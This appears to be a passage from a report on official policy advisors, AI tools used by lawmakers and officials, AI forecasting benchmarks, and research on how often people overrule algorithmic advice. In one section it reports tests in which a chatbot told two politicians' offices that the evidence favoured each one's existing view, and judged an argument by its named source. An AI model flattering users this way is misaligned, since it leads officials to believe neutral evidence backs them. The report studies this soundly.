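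That letter, dated 19 November 2026, is part of a new campaign to do so. Its signatories, from organisations with differing views on technology policy, ask for $20 million, compared with the $48 million in today's money that the office received in its last full year. They argue that Congress now relies for technical facts on the companies and government agencies it is supposed to check, particularly on artificial intelligence. They also say the old office's advice saved the government several times what it cost, although such savings are difficult to verify.

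A bipartisan group in the House had introduced a bill to rebuild the office three weeks earlier. Under the bill, the office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one specifies no funding.

Speed alone might not give a new office much influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that such an office would last only if members brought it their questions early and kept coming back. The CBO has steady demand for its work because committees need its estimates to get bills through. Rocco partly attributes the CBO's survival to the budget committees' need for its numbers.

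### Attempts to weaken or bypass the CBO

Politicians of both parties have tried to get rid of people whose estimates they disliked. In 2021 some Democratic Senate staff drew up a list of possible replacements for Swagel after the CBO published unfavourable estimates of a higher minimum wage, according to Washington Monthly (2025). Democratic leaders kept him, and he was reappointed in 2023 with the support of House Republicans and Senate Democrats.

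Republicans criticized Swagel in 2025 even though he is a Republican economist. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, described a "chorus of condemnation" from congressional leaders, the White House press secretary and Trump. In January 2026 a Republican congressman introduced a resolution, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office*, to dismiss Swagel immediately, and it went to the House Budget Committee. The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* notes that either chamber can remove the director by passing such a resolution, so a majority in one chamber would be enough.

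Trump is also trying to install an ally at another of Congress's watchdogs. On 16 November he nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to a 15-year term as Comptroller General (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). The Comptroller General's agency has repeatedly found that the administration illegally withheld money Congress had approved. The White House budget office disputes those findings, and the agency has not gone to court to enforce them. Democrats say the nomination is an attempt to avoid oversight.

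Other proposals would leave the CBO in place but let committees get their estimates elsewhere. The *REPEAL CBO Requirements Act*, which Representative Claudia Tenney introduced in March 2025, would let the chair of almost any committee in either chamber use a private accounting firm instead. According to congress.wiki, the firm would have to be one of the ten largest, and its estimate would replace the CBO's when Congress enforced its budget rules. The bill has not advanced since Tenney introduced it.

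One objection is that large accounting firms have clients with a stake in the legislation. The arrangement could also produce misleading estimates even if every firm were honest. Suppose a bill will cost $100 billion, and ten firms produce unbiased estimates with a typical error of $10 billion. A committee chair who consulted all ten and submitted the lowest estimate would report about $85 billion on average. The CBO makes errors too, but a chair can't choose among ten versions of its estimate.

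Gingrich has proposed abolishing the CBO and hiring three to five competing firms. In a column for Fox News, he argued that Congress could give more work to the firms whose forecasts turned out best. He accused the CBO of underestimating the benefits of market-oriented policies, and said it had "arguably killed" the Republican attempt to replace the Affordable Care Act by estimating that 24 million fewer people would have insurance. Under his plan, Congress couldn't test the firms' forecasts for bills that fail, as that one did, because those bills produce no results. For bills that pass, the results may take a decade to arrive, by which time the members who chose the firm may have left.

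Republicans have also attacked the CBO more directly. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2019) describes one failed amendment to cut the CBO's budget by 50.4% and another to outsource most of its scoring. The 50.4% came from the gap between the number of people the CBO forecast would gain insurance under the Affordable Care Act and the number who did. A milder bill from April 2026, the *Cost Estimate Clarity Act*, would keep the CBO's role but require its estimates to include the effects of its baseline assumptions.

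Members still wanted the CBO's help after the 2025 vote. Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* (2026) quotes a report that a large group of House Republicans planned to meet Swagel that July, as they argued over how to pay for another party-line bill.

### When advice is hard to ignore

Three things seem to make official advice hard to override. The first is a rule whose outcome depends on the advice. The second is an audience that can punish politicians for departing from the advice, such as lenders, the press or a few swing legislators. The third is the lack of a rival estimate that the audience, or the people who enforce the rule, will accept.

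| Case | Rule tied to the advice | Audience able to punish | Accepted rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 tax law | Yes | Too few Republicans objected | None for enforcing the limits | Passed, with expiry dates |
| 2025 tax law | Yes, but the Budget Committee chose the estimate | Too few Republicans objected | Current policy score | Passed, with the 2017 cuts made permanent |
| 2022 mini-budget | No | Lenders and Conservative MPs | None | Mostly withdrawn |
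| OTA | No | None | Other agencies and outside experts | Closed |

The 2017 law suggests that a rule can change the form of a policy without stopping it. In 2025 the same kind of rule had less effect because Republicans had another estimate and a presiding officer willing to accept it. The mini-budget shows that an audience, in this case lenders, can force a government to retreat even when no rule requires it. Rachel Reeves's benefit cuts in March 2025 fit this pattern too, because she had promised lenders she would meet her fiscal rule and had no alternative to the OBR's forecast.

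These cases disprove the claim that an official estimate can block a policy by itself, but they can't establish that the three conditions are the right ones. Three conditions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and there are only four cases, two of which involve the same party and many of the same tax cuts. Dramatic conflicts also attract attention, while a minister who quietly drops a plan after seeing an estimate may leave no record. And it is easy to decide in hindsight that a rival estimate was "accepted" just because the politicians who used it won.

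Comparisons within one institution are more informative. In the 1980s, members of Congress heeded the CBO's estimates of federal costs but mostly ignored its estimates of state and local costs, which weren't tied to a budget limit. Similarly, most of the House moderates who had held out for the CBO's score of Build Back Better then relied on a rival estimate, the Treasury's, for enforcement revenue.

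## AI tools that advise lawmakers and officials, and how well they forecast

By late 2026, lawmakers and officials were using AI to summarise documents, draft text and suggest ideas, and budget analysts were using it to write code and break down tax law. The best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with leading human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. This doesn't show that AI can estimate a bill's cost over ten years, because such an estimate compares the future with the bill to the future without it, and only one of those can be observed.

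### Summaries and drafts

The British government built a chatbot for civil servants called Redbox, which could condense long papers into notes for the Cabinet. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that in the summer of 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users sending about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it, partly because Microsoft had made a rival chatbot free to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use a business version of ChatGPT, and the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini.

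The Swiss government has a similar tool, GovGPT, which runs on a model from Meta. The German states of Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have F13 and LLMoin, respectively. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, found many such tools in public registers. The registers describe what the tools are for, but there is little public evidence of what officials ask them. The group warns that when several officials ask chatbots similar questions, similar answers can look like independent agreement.

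Legislators use AI to draft laws. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) say the first law written entirely by AI came from Brazil in 2023. Within a year, the French government had built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of legislative staff in US states reported using AI, and another two-fifths were considering it.

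In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US House, used an AI tool to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion of spending and tax cuts. The tool, which House Budget Committee chair Jodey Arrington called the "Byrd Bot", searches documents and drafts text meant to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. House Republicans had lost some policies they wanted in the 2025 tax law because the Senate parliamentarian judged them ineligible. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group's summary of the plan said the tool would help "preempt Democrat challenges".

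The Byrd Bot predicts the judgment of another advisor, the parliamentarian. The parliamentarian can catch the mistake if the tool wrongly approves a provision, but if it wrongly flags one, staff may drop the provision before the parliamentarian sees it, and nobody will discover the error. Bloomberg Government gives no figures for how often the tool is right.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also uses AI. It set up a working group in April 2023, let staff try ChatGPT that July, and began evaluating an AI coding assistant in November. All its staff now have access to two secure AI platforms. The CBO says staff use them for tasks such as writing computer code, summarising draft legislation and writing documentation. It doesn't mention producing cost estimates, but these tasks can still affect an estimate. For example, if an AI summary of a long bill leaves out a clause that extends a benefit,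 an analyst who relies on the summary will leave out the cost of the extension.

### Chatbots that advise ministers

Some political leaders have said they consult chatbots themselves. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension", a tax break for people who work past retirement age. He found it "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording", but didn't name the tool. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used chatbots for a second opinion.

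Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He gives it unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the answer and then tries again, usually four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

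In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT while he was technology secretary. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". These refusals prevent outsiders from comparing the advice with the decision, which is the only way they can test for de facto authority.

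Albania has presented a system called Diella as an "AI minister" for public procurement. Diella counts as an advisor only if an official still makes the final choice of contractor.

AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests of how chatbots respond to the kinds of prompts officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asked a chatbot for replies to two politicians' offices that wanted to know which position on regulating AI the evidence supported most strongly. The chatbot told the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, but told Merz's office that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence in both answers.

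The two emails also described different worries, so the test can't separate the effect of the politician's name from the effect of the question's wording. Either way, the answer agreed with the politician's existing view. A chatbot that does this has little control over the decision, but it can make each politician wrongly believe that neutral evidence supports their view.

A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when the source was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Its output gave the reason that the foundation was unlikely to have said this. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. An official who checked the answer for factual errors might never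 notice that the rating depended on the named source. AlgorithmWatch stresses that these were a few examples and that similar changes often made no difference.

### The 2025 tariff formula

The best-known claim that a chatbot influenced national policy concerns the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025. Observers soon found that they could reproduce many of the rates by dividing the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and halving the result. A country that sold the United States $10 billion of goods and bought $4 billion would face a 30% tariff. This explains why some very poor countries, which sell goods to the United States but can afford few American products, faced high tariffs.

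People then found that several chatbots suggested the same approach when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simple and risky. The tariffs' similarity to these answers doesn't establish that anyone in the administration asked a chatbot, and AlgorithmWatch calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

The match has other possible explanations. The formula needs only two published figures per country, so an official in a hurry could have thought of it without a chatbot. Chatbots learn from human writing, so officials and chatbots could have drawn on the same ideas. People also chose their prompts after seeing the tariffs, which made a match easier to find. Better evidence would have to come from the officials involved or from records of their work.

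### Budget estimates

RAND, an American research institute, uses AI in a budget model that it presented in February 2026. Its researchers split the federal tax code into small pieces and trained an AI system to label what each piece refers to, such as a particular type of company. They then mapped how the provisions relate and began linking them to tax forms and taxpayer data. In RAND's *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026), project co-director Jeffrey Wenger says this lets the team study how one corporate tax change interacts with another. Conventional models, by contrast, might adjust only three or four broad settings.

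According to Wenger, the AI mainly maps the law. Economists still have to work out how people and companies would respond to a change in the law. RAND's study of how to reduce the federal debt didn't use the tax tools.

RAND also doesn't have to follow the CBO's rules. It analysed a bill that would let workers without an employer pension join a government savings plan with matching contributions. Wenger says the plan would pay for itself within 25 years because retired workers would depend less on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Most of that saving would fall outside the CBO's usual ten-year window. This gives the bill's supporters a rival estimate, although nobody can check it against results until about 2050.

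Republican congressmen Glenn Grothman and Addison McDowell asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) whether it had considered an AI platform that would give congressional offices quick, informal cost estimates. The CBO replied in January 2026 that it had not yet done so. It said it would need engineers and money, and would have to prevent the platform from revealing confidential data. It offered to draw up a plan if Congress wanted one.

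### How researchers test AI forecasts

Several companies sell AI systems that forecast events. These systems typically search for news and data, run several models and combine the answers into a probability. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that hiring a team of skilled human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so cheap AI forecasts could reach many more decision-makers. But he also says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously.

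Researchers test a forecaster by asking questions whose answers aren't yet known, recording the forecaster's probabilities, and waiting for the outcomes. Testing on past events is faster, but an AI may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters.

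The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone forecasts whether three bills will pass this year:

| Bill | Forecast | Passed? | Squared error |
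|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| C | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.18 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than guessing. Squaring the errors rewards honest forecasts, because someone who believes a bill has a 70% chance of passing can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will pass.

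ForecastBench, the main public test that compares AI with expert forecasters, converts these Brier scores to a scale on which answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. It subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100, so the forecaster in the table would score about 58.

### Results on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI models forecast. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the term "superforecasters" for a small group of people who predicted political and economic events unusually well. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in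 late 2026.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports how they compared in the autumn.

| Forecaster | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
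| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| General chatbot models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. Harford observes that this is much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems keep answering new questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same criticism in *Not So Fast*. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the superforecasters had to answer many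 questions quickly and without working in teams, which may have lowered their score.

Half the questions on ForecastBench come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events or publish predictions. Forecasters see the market price or prediction from ten days before their answers are due. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's own in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that were clearly more accurate, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close.

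The institute's own basic AI models typically scored 51.5 on these questions without the market price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Specialised systems may depend on the price less because they have search tools that these models lacked. But there is usually no market in the ten-year cost of a draft bill, so an AI estimating that cost would have no market price to use.

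### Results in Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same period, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A typical question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus uses a separate set of questions to pick the ten best AI systems, then compares their combined forecast with that of ten professionals. The table shows the combined AI forecast's average score per question, where zero is a draw and a negative number means the professionals won.

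| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are too close to tell which team was better. Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places, including the top four, but they had taken nine of the top ten in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August, while the contest was still running. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with one of the companies that compete in them, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't match the best humans.

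A government that bought an AI forecaster without checking its record could do much worse than these results suggest. When Wilson combined all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.1.

### From short forecasts to ten-year estimates

ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of the questions resolved so far cover short periods, as Good Judgment points out. Metaculus settles its tournament questions within months. An AI system can therefore build a record of hundreds of short-term forecasts in a year, but a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2036. By then, the system's developer will probably have replaced it many times.

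Small errors also grow over a decade. If a forecaster overestimates annual growth in tax revenue by half a percentage point, the revenue forecast will be about 0.5% too high after one year and 5% too high after ten. Short tests might not detect the error, but over ten years it could exceed the cost of most bills.

Long forecasts also leave more time for developments with few precedents. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. He counts among these failures a summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, that year. A ten-year budget projection has to assume how much advances in AI will raise productivity.

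A cost estimate also has to give an amount, whereas ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus includes questions with numerical answers, and the AI team did better than the professionals on these in spring 2026. But there were only 21 of them, too few to show that AI is better at forecasting quantities.

### What would happen if a law passed

A budget score depends on a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if Congress passes a bill. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and Alexander reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI had improved but still trailed superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute expected results from a new test within a few months.

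Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a lawmaker about what a bill would do. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession next year, and Congress has an 80% chance of passing a hiring subsidy if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. Without the subsidy, unemployment would be 8% in a recession and 5% otherwise. The subsidy would lower it by half a percentage point in either case.

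The subsidy lowers unemployment by half a point. But there is probably a recession if Congress passes it and probably not if Congress doesn't, so a perfect forecaster would expect unemployment of 6.9% in the first case and 5.6% in the second. Both forecasts are correct, but a lawmaker who compared them would conclude that the subsidy raises unemployment by 1.3 points.

The solution in this example is to make separate forecasts with and without a recession. Alexander suggests that AI could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting all of them would be unreasonable to ask of a human team but fairly easy for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though he knows of no studies of how well this works. The forecaster would also need to know which conditions matter.

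Nobody can directly compare what happens with and without the subsidy, because Congress either passes it or doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what that decision caused. This could show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to questions of cause and effect. But Freeciv follows fixed rules, while taxpayers, companies and state governments can find new ways to respond to a law.

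The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can't check its cost estimates against results when a bill fails, and it has the same difficulty with some measures that pass, such as the extra tax enforcement that Congress funded in 2022. An AI's good record on short questions therefore doesn't show that its cost estimates are better than the CBO's, and there may never be enough results to tell which is more accurate.

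Budget rules require the CBO to assume that a temporary tax cut will expire on schedule, even when, as Wenger puts it, there is "virtually no likelihood" that taxes will go back up. A good forecaster would expect Congress to extend the cut and would report a higher cost. That figure might be more useful to a voter, but it would be the wrong one for enforcing a budget limit.

### Comparing estimates with official figures

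Researchers can also compare a model's estimates with official ones. This doesn't require a ten-year wait, but it measures agreement with the official estimators, who may be wrong themselves. *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, makes this comparison for two conventional models that the service uses to give congressional offices early, unofficial estimates. Both models apply the tax rules to a large sample of taxpayers and add up the results, and neither is a language model.

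The two models' 2026 figures for six existing tax provisions differed from those of Congress's official tax estimators by 1% to 23%. CRS then ran both models on 11 hypothetical tax changes. Their estimates of the revenue from raising the top income tax rate to 39.6% were nearly the same, at about $460 billion over ten years. But their estimates of the cost of increasing a deduction for business owners from 20% to 25% were $199 billion and $67 billion.

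CRS traces much of the disagreement to missing data. Both models start from a public sample of 2015 tax returns, which doesn't directly report some of the business figures needed to calculate the deduction, so their designers had to estimate them. The official estimators have more recent, confidential tax records. A language model without those records would also have to estimate the figures, however well it reasoned about the law.

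## How often people overrule algorithmic advice

Officials differ widely in how often they overrule algorithms. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 4% of recommendations, while judges in Kentucky departed from most of theirs. Both groups, like the officials in most field studies so far, used simple scoring formulas, not language models. Research on advice from language models is newer and mostly concerns doctors and members of the public.

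### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training and other help, while those in profile III could get hardly any. The software gave each of 24 answers up to eight points and recommended a profile. A counsellor entered most of the answers during an interview. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains that the designers meant the tool only to advise and left the final decision to the counsellor.

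Counsellors seldom changed the profiles the tool assigned. An early count put the share they changed at 0.6%, and later research put it below 4%. They left the rest unchanged even though 44% of job centre staff said in an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

The counsellors had very little time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds per question. Counsellors had to justify their choice of profile only if it differed from the recommendation.

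The official override rate missed some of the counsellors' disagreement. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. A counsellor who chose answers to produce a particular profile would appear in the statistics as agreeing with the computer. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the same researchers, concludes that staff worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

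The labour ministry gained most from the counsellors' deference. It had no direct authority over whom the local job centres helped, but it controlled the formula. Without telling parliament or the public, it set the points so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70% for profile II and 15% for each of the others, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. The ministry acquired de facto authority over individual cases through advice that counsellors were free to reject.

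The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the law itself should have specified which personal data the system could use. The government dropped the system the following year.

### Domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police enter information about the case into VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of further violence. The resulting score affects how much protection she receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time.

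That figure comes from a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data. But Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure for an investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

The rules also restricted how officers could disagree with a score. In the version that police used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, so the 5% of altered scores can include only increases.

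The investigation found that since 2007 at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. Judges had reviewed 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Some low scores were therefore disastrously wrong, but whether officers would have done better by overruling the system more often depends on whether they could have recognised which ones.

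Officers in Spain would have found it difficult to tell which low risk ratings to raise. Spain's interior ministry says that about 14% of women rated at low risk reported further harm. If officers had raised every low rating, they would have been right in about 14 cases out of 100, judging by reported harm. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, a public record about a risk tool for two English police forces, argues that officers can't accurately predict domestic harm without a tool.

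Still, Spanish officers probably accepted some scores that were open to dispute. When forensic teams assessed urgent cases, they disagreed with the police in 11.6% of reports. The forensic teams may sometimes have been wrong, and these cases may not have been typical.

Spain replaced the system with VioGén-2 in October 2024 and introduced new procedures in July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The 95% figure therefore describes the older version, which used a questionnaire with fixed weights and did not use machine learning.

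### A British immigration tool

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends what officials should do next in a case. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 reportedly showed that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. The Home Office said that officials considered every case individually. The reports gave no override rate, so they can't show whether the requirement made officials more deferential.

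### Judges in the United States

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges who departed from this default had to give a reason, but a few words were enough.

Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the risk assessment's recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail at the first bail decision. Fewer than a third were. The law requiring the assessments initially changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

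*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when sentencing people for certain non-violent crimes. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The study found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

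One reason was that Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose scores tended to be high. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that his youth makes him less to blame. An override can therefore mean that the official has a different goal from the tool's designers, rather than that he disagrees with the forecast.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives better evidence of how much a score changes decisions. Researchers calculated a bail recommendation in each of 1,891 cases, and the court saw it in about half of them, chosen at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the court's choice between cash bail and release without cash bail matched the recommendation about 76% of the time when the court saw it and 70% of the time when it didn't.

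Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement with it by only about six decisions in every 100. Someone who looked only at the cases with a visible score would have seen 24% of recommendations overridden, and might have wrongly concluded that the score determined the other 76% of decisions. The trial found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the court's decisions.

### Child-welfare workers

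In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk that the child will later need to be removed from home, before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and described the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

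Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a high score. They could judge the score against the family's records and what the caller told them.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms as governments expect. Allegheny is evidence that partial oversight is sometimes possible, because staff there noticed that some scores didn't fit the case, though they didn't catch every error.

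In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When caseworkers' decisions differed from the score, they explained that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and on particular risk factors. A single override rate would not show this pattern, because the same tool might have a great deal of influence over some cases and almost none over others.

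### Why good advice has a low override rate

People should rarely overrule an advisor that is nearly always right. To tell whether they agree for good reasons, an observer needs to know how often they reject wrong recommendations.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and reject 20 of them. The first office has an excellent advisor and staff who check its advice. The second has a poor advisor and staff who reject recommendations more or less at random.

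| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate on wrong recommendations | 80% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 8 | 212 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the careless one makes more than 26 times as many mistakes. If someone altered 100 correct recommendations to make them wrong, the careful office would accept about 20 and the careless office about 98. The advisor in the careless office has de facto authority, because changing its advice almost always changes the decision. In the careful office, staff usually follow the advice only if it is right.

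An organisation could run this test by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones. If staff accepted a wrong one, the organisation would correct it before it took effect. In Allegheny, the technical fault accidentally created a similar test.

The method works less well for a ten-year cost estimate, since nobody knows the right answer. A tester could misplace a decimal point or leave out a clause of the bill and see whether anyone noticed. But staff might catch all these mistakes and still accept a bad assumption about how many people would claim a benefit.

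The careless office shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper by Medaglia on how this can affect officials who evaluate policies. They may accept an AI's findings over contrary evidence from local experts, or not look for problems because they assume the system must be right.

### Advice from language models

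In a 2025 study in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct suggestions.

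If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. A course of about 20 hours on using AI, which all the doctors had taken, didn't protect them. But the study was small, and the doctors had no patients to examine.

Explanations don't reliably help people spot errors either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when they noticed that its explanation contradicted itself. An official might therefore benefit more from a link to the relevant clause of a bill than from a fluent paragraph explaining it.

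*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that found people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A minister who already favours a policy may therefore be less likely to notice a bad argument for it.

It isn't clear whether professionals defer more than lay people. In experiments from before chatbots, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The doctors in Pakistan, however, accepted advice that misled them.

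People also defer to human advisors. In three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who made the same prediction. An organisation that replaced an unchecked human advisor with an unchecked AI might overrule the advice about as often as before.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Users often left out important details or didn't pick out the right suggestion from the conversation.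 The models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users.

### Consulting an AI and letting it act

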